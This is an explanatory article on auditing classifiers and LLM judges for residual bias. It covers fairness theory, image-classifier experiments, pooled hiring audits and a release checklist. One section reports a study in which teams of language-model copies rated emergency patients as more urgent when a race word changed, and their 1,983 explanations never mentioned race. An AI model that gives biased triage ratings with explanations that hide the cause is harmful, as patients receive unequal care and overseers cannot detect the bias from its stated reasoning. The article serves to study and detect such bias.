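For example, a judge that always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated overall if people choose that answer half the time. But if people always choose it in a hidden group that makes up a fifth of comparisons, the judge is off by 50 percentage points there. Identifying the group's comparisons for CallM removes this problem. The guaranteed limit on bias is still looser for smaller groups. Other things being equal, it is ten times as loose for a group that is 100 times rarer.

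On five datasets, the paper reports smaller calibration errors and better predictions of human preferences. The groups it names are all defined by answers' position, length or whether they came from the judge's own family of models. An operator could instead define a demographic group, such as comparisons in which only the first answer is in African American English, but that use still needs testing.

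CallM also corrects the judge towards the human labels, so it reproduces any bias in them. It equalises average errors rather than the outputs within each pair, so the corrected judge can still change its verdict when someone swaps a group word.

These corrections suit a judge whose verdicts people use to measure or compare systems. CallM is better than retraining when the operator has plenty of trustworthy labels for each group and new texts will resemble the labelled ones. Averaging over swapped texts is better when there are no labels and the bias is known to enter through a short list of words.

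Retraining the judge has an advantage over correcting its scores when those scores will be used to train another model. Reinforcement learning changes the kind of answers the judge scores, so a correction fitted to earlier answers can become inaccurate during training.

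## Checking for the bias that remains after training

Developers usually check a retrained classifier with the same measure it was trained to improve, so a good score may show only that the training worked as intended. Residual bias, the bias that remains after training, can come from a signal that the training pairs never changed. It can also appear when the classifier becomes part of a larger system.

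### How counterfactual and group fairness relate

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that passing counterfactual tests is nearly equivalent to treating groups equally on average. If the two were fully equivalent, one test would be enough.

A counterfactually fair prediction depends on background factors that the sensitive attribute doesn't influence. The first half of their argument works only if those factors have the same distribution in both groups. The predictions then have the same distribution too, which is demographic parity. In the car insurance example, the fair premium depended only on aggressiveness, and both groups were equally aggressive, so they paid the same on average. Kusner and colleagues had already given a version of this result in an appendix to their original paper.

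*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without hidden common causes, counterfactually fair admissions would have demographic parity. Under that assumption, testers can easily rule out counterfactual fairness by finding a gap in overall admission rates. Berkeley's admissions had such a gap between men and women, so they fail the test even if every department treated the sexes alike, because counterfactual fairness also counts the effect of sex through the choice of department.

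The argument is weak in its second half, where Rosenblatt and Witter claimed that a trivial change makes any classifier with demographic parity counterfactually fair. The developer declares the prediction itself to be the background factor. The prediction has the same distribution in both groups, as a background factor should, and changing the group in the equations doesn't alter it.

Silva (2024), a co-author of the original definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a number invented this way does not show what would have happened to a real person. In Silva's counterexample, an employer converts each test score into standard deviations above or below the average for the applicant's group. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the results have demographic parity.

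Suppose an applicant scores one standard deviation above the average for group A. How the same person would have scored in group B depends on ρ, the correlation between people's scores in the two situations. If ρ = 1, the person would be one standard deviation above group B's average and get the same prediction. If ρ = 0.5, the expected score is only half a standard deviation above that average, and individual scores would vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.87. No dataset can reveal ρ, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

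Silva is right on the point that matters to testers, because a causal model chosen to make a classifier look fair is not evidence that it is fair. Rosenblatt and Witter say they can build a causal model of their choice, and their theorem may hold on those terms. But one of the two simple methods that did best in their experiments is almost exactly the standardisation in Silva's counterexample. Silva adds that even the first half of their claim can fail when the attribute and the other features share a cause, or when the fairness rule permits some causal routes from the attribute to the decision.

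### Choosing the group statistic to check

A counterfactually fair classifier may satisfy one group fairness criterion and fail others, depending on how the data became biased. Veitch and colleagues showed part of this for text, and Anthis and Veitch later worked out three common cases in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023).

| Source of the bias | Example | Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to |
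|---|---|---|
| The group affects the recorded label but not the true one | Police report and prosecute one group's crimes more often | Demographic parity |
| The group and the label both affect who enters the data | Wealthier people and sick people are more likely to have lab tests | Equalized odds |
| The group and the input features both affect who enters the data | A bank has records only for people who chose to be its customers | Calibration |

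Calibration here is the condition introduced earlier as predictive parity.

The equivalences depend on strong assumptions. Nothing can cause both the group and the other features, the link between group and label must be spurious, and effects must not cancel out. Anthis and Veitch tested the theory on census data with an artificial group attribute. In each of three datasets, a counterfactually fair predictor had a gap of 0.004 or less on the statistic the theory predicted. Its gaps on the other two statistics ranged from 0.08 to 0.82, so a developer who checked the wrong one would have thought the predictor unfair. Because the researchers built the datasets to fit their assumptions, the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real data behave this way.

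The same experiment shows that accuracy figures can mislead when the labels are biased. Measured against the biased labels, the fair predictor scored 77.0% and an ordinary one scored 82.8%. Measured against the unbiased labels, the fair predictor scored 82.0% and the ordinary one 80.3%. Some of the accuracy that a fairness method seems to lose may be accuracy at reproducing biased labels.

### Fairer on pairs but not between groups

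One of those assumptions doesn't hold for photographs. In a photo, the sensitive attribute is a visible feature, such as a beard or the shape of a jaw. Long hair and smooth jaws are both more common among women, but a smooth jaw doesn't cause long hair.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested what this does to pair training. They used an image editor to change people's apparent sex in two photo datasets, CelebA and LFW, and kept only the pairs that passed human review. The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. The flip rate, which the paper calls counterfactual disparity, is measured on the edited pairs, and the equalized-odds gap is measured on the original test photos. This gap is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gives a particular answer to photos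 with the same true label.

| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flip rate | CelebA equalized-odds gap | LFW accuracy | LFW flip rate | LFW equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 | 90.85% | 18.06% | 7.66 |
| Augmentation | 95.41% | 4.65% | 44.71 | 90.34% | 12.15% | 7.86 |
| Pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 | 89.77% | 9.20% | 8.74 |
| Distillation | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 | 89.26% | 7.94% | 1.88 |

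Pair training, which here penalises the squared difference between the two images' logits, cut the flip rate by three quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW. The equalized-odds gap rose on both datasets. Those rises could be chance, since the ordinary classifier's gap on CelebA had a standard deviation of 5.57 points across four training runs. It is safer to conclude that pair training did not reduce the gap.

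The likely cause is that the edits changed features such as beards, jaws and hairlines but were not meant to change hair length. A classifier can learn to ignore the edited features and rely more on hair length, which the penalty doesn't cover. To check this, Jung and colleagues lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 CelebA photos. The ordinary classifier's prediction changed for 15.3% of them and the pair-trained classifier's for 20.4%. The difference is only about eight photos, but experiments on artificial images also support this explanation. In those experiments, the researchers controlled how strongly a second attribute was correlated with the sensitive one, and pairing failed the group test when the correlation was strong.

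They also prove a limit on the gap between the sexes that can remain when a classifier passes the counterfactual test perfectly. For each image, there is a maximum amount by which a change in hair length could alter the classifier's chance of giving a particular answer. The gap for that answer can be no larger than the average of this maximum over images with the same true label. So there is no gap if hair length makes no difference to the classifier, while a big difference allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. "Hair length" here stands for every attribute that is correlated with sex but not caused by it, so ruling out one doesn't rule out the rest.

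Their remedy is a form of distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to copy another, the teacher. The teacher is the ordinary classifier, because it relies on hair length less than the pair-trained one does. For an original image x and its edited copy x′, the student has to match the same target for both:

target = ½ [T(x) + T(x′)]

T is the teacher's output. If the teacher gives the two images logits of 3 and 1, the student should give both a 2. The shared target reduces flips, and copying the teacher discourages the student from switching to hair length. The full method also includes the pairing penalty, and on CelebA it matches the network's internal features instead of its logits.

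Distillation reduced the gap by roughly three quarters on both datasets and lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.5 points, but a gap of 13 points is still large. Distillation also has a smaller advantage over group-level training than over pairing. When the researchers added the edited photos to the training data of a method that uses MMD, the same distance as MinDiff, that method reached a gap of 14.36 on CelebA, which is within the margin of error of distillation's result.

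Without the edited photos, that MMD method cut the LFW gap to 2.15 but left the flip rate at 16.07%, little better than with ordinary training. So a good group result can't replace a pair test either.

Jung and colleagues suggest a way to find other attributes like hair length. The tester lists attributes and trains a simple classifier to predict each one from the pair-trained network's internal features. These classifiers identified hats 73% of the time, fringes 68% and hair length 65%, but pale skin only 51%, although all four are strongly correlated with sex in the data. The first three are therefore worth investigating, but a network can contain information without using it, so the tester still has to change each attribute in the photos and see whether the network's answers change.

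### Bias that enters before the last step

Many systems now combine several models, and testing one part can miss bias that comes from another. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied teams of five copies of a language model that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. The copies first answer alone, then exchange views for two rounds. A final step uses their answers to make the decision. Each team judged 120 real cases in several versions that differed only in a word for the patient's race. The study covered five models and four patterns of communication, such as a chain in which each copy receives only the previous copy's answer.

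All 20 combinations rated the Black version as more urgent than the white version on average. The difference ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 levels on a five-level scale, equivalent to a net change of one level in about two to eight of the 120 cases. This matters even though the difference is small and could be seen as correcting for past neglect, because emergency care is limited and the difference came from a word rather than a symptom.

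Ordinary checks would have missed the bias. On the 60 cases used to measure accuracy, the average error for the two versions never differed by more than 0.044 of a level. Reading the records wouldn't have revealed the bias either. In a rerun where the copies had to give explanations, 62 of 720 pairs got different final ratings, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind them mentioned race.

Wang and colleagues also claim that the pattern of communication determines whether a team amplifies its members' bias, but the evidence is weak. The copies give their first answers before they communicate, so the pattern can't affect those answers. Yet Mistral's initial gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 between patterns. Chance variation that large could explain most of the differences attributed to the pattern. The evidence on the gap's direction is stronger, since the gap favoured the Black version in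 57 of 60 runs and was zero in the other three.

A counterfactual test of a single copy would have caught this bias, because each model working alone changed its rating in 6% to 11% of cases, mostly in the same direction. A test of the final step could have missed it. Removing every race word from that step's input moved the gap by no more than about 0.02. A tester would then have had no race words to swap, but the bias was still present in the urgency ratings the copies had already given. Telling the final step to be fair made just as little difference, and telling every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

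The results for sex were different. Neither a single model nor the team's final decisions showed a disparity, but when the copies communicated through a central one, their requests for scans shifted towards male patients during the discussion. The difference between the versions changed in ten cases, and all ten shifted in that direction. Ten cases is a small sample, and a disparity that doesn't reach the final decision does less harm, but testing the model alone would not have predicted this one.

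The simplest remedy was to remove the patient's race from the case given to every copy. This makes the gap zero by design and barely affected accuracy, but it may fail when other details reveal race. The researchers prefer to give each copy a different version of the patient. When every copy could read all the others' answers, this cut the gap between the copies given the Black and white versions by 67% to 94%. The test for any remedy is to run the whole system on each version and compare the final decisions.

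### Disparities that disappear in a pooled audit

A system can also pass because the audit averages over too much. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million job applications from 2018 to 2022, all screened by classifiers from one company, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a classifier for each position determines whether to recommend them based on how they play.

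Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Asian rate was 0.91 of the white rate and the Black rate was 0.90, both above the 0.8 rule of thumb for detecting adverse impact. The researchers then calculated the ratios for each position separately, counting a failure only when the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The classifiers failed for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and for Asian applicants in 5.3%. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the classifiers failed for Black applicants.

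Pooling hides this because differences in one job offset differences in another. If a classifier recommends 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for a second job with the same number of applicants, the pooled ratio is 1 even though both jobs fail. Grouping similar jobs doesn't solve the problem. In business and finance, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, but 14% of the individual positions failed.

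pymetrics tries to remove bias from every classifier it builds. In a study that it funded, outside researchers had inspected seven of them and found that training did include a constraint against such disparities. A constraint that holds in training may not hold for the people who later apply. In a discussion published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but said there was no causal evidence. A pair test can't easily settle this, because nobody knows how to change only the race in a record of someone playing a game.

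These ratios justify an investigation but don't prove discrimination, because Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell which applicants were suitable, and about 60% had not reported their race. Even separate tests for each position miss some effects that can be noticed only with data from many employers. For example, 4% of the people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce.

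New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, regulates hiring algorithms directly. Its bias audits measure the same kind of ratio, comparing how often a tool selects people from different groups. Under the city's guidance, a vendor can give an independent auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example appears to combine all of this data before calculating the ratios, which would hide the failures they found.

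Ratios of selection rates also can't show whether a tool rejects qualified people from one group more often than those from another, or whether an applicant would have done better as a member of a different group. Employers have some discretion over whether the law covers them, which has limited its effect.

### A release test

A developer can check for all of these failures before releasing a classifier. The developer should set the limits for each step in writing before anyone sees the results. The test data should also be new, because a team that keeps retraining until it passes is fitting the classifier to the test.

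1. **Unseen terms.** Build pairs from group words, names and phrasings that were not in the training pairs. This catches a classifier that has learned to ignore a particular list of words and still reacts to the rest, as Garg and colleagues' filters did.
2. **Other pathways.** Change dialect, topic, hobbies and similar signals one at a time, or hair and clothing in photos. This catches bias that has moved from the signal the training penalised to another one, as seems to have happened with hair length.
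3. **Group error rates on real data.** Compare false positive and true positive rates between groups on independently labelled examples. Do this for each role, language or product as well as overall. This catches bias that no edited pair reproduces and disparities that cancel out in a pooled figure. If the labels themselves are biased, correct a sample of them first.
4. **Asymmetric cases.** Check that pairs such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" still get different scores, in the right direction. This catches a filter that achieved a small counterfactual gap by ignoring group words altogether and now misses insults.
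5. **The full system.** Run each version of an input through everything that affects the final decision, including other models, prompts and thresholds. Run identical inputs twice to measure random variation. This catches bias that enters before or after the part the developer retrained.
6. **Repetition after updates.** Run all the steps again when a model, prompt, threshold or supplier changes, or when the system gets a new kind of user. This catches old bias that returns and new bias that arrives with an update.

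A team that fixes a failure should start again from the first step, because the fix can cause a failure elsewhere. For example, if a developer added a pairing penalty to reduce a high flip rate on CelebA, the classifier would pass the pair test but still have an equalized-odds gap of about 50 points.
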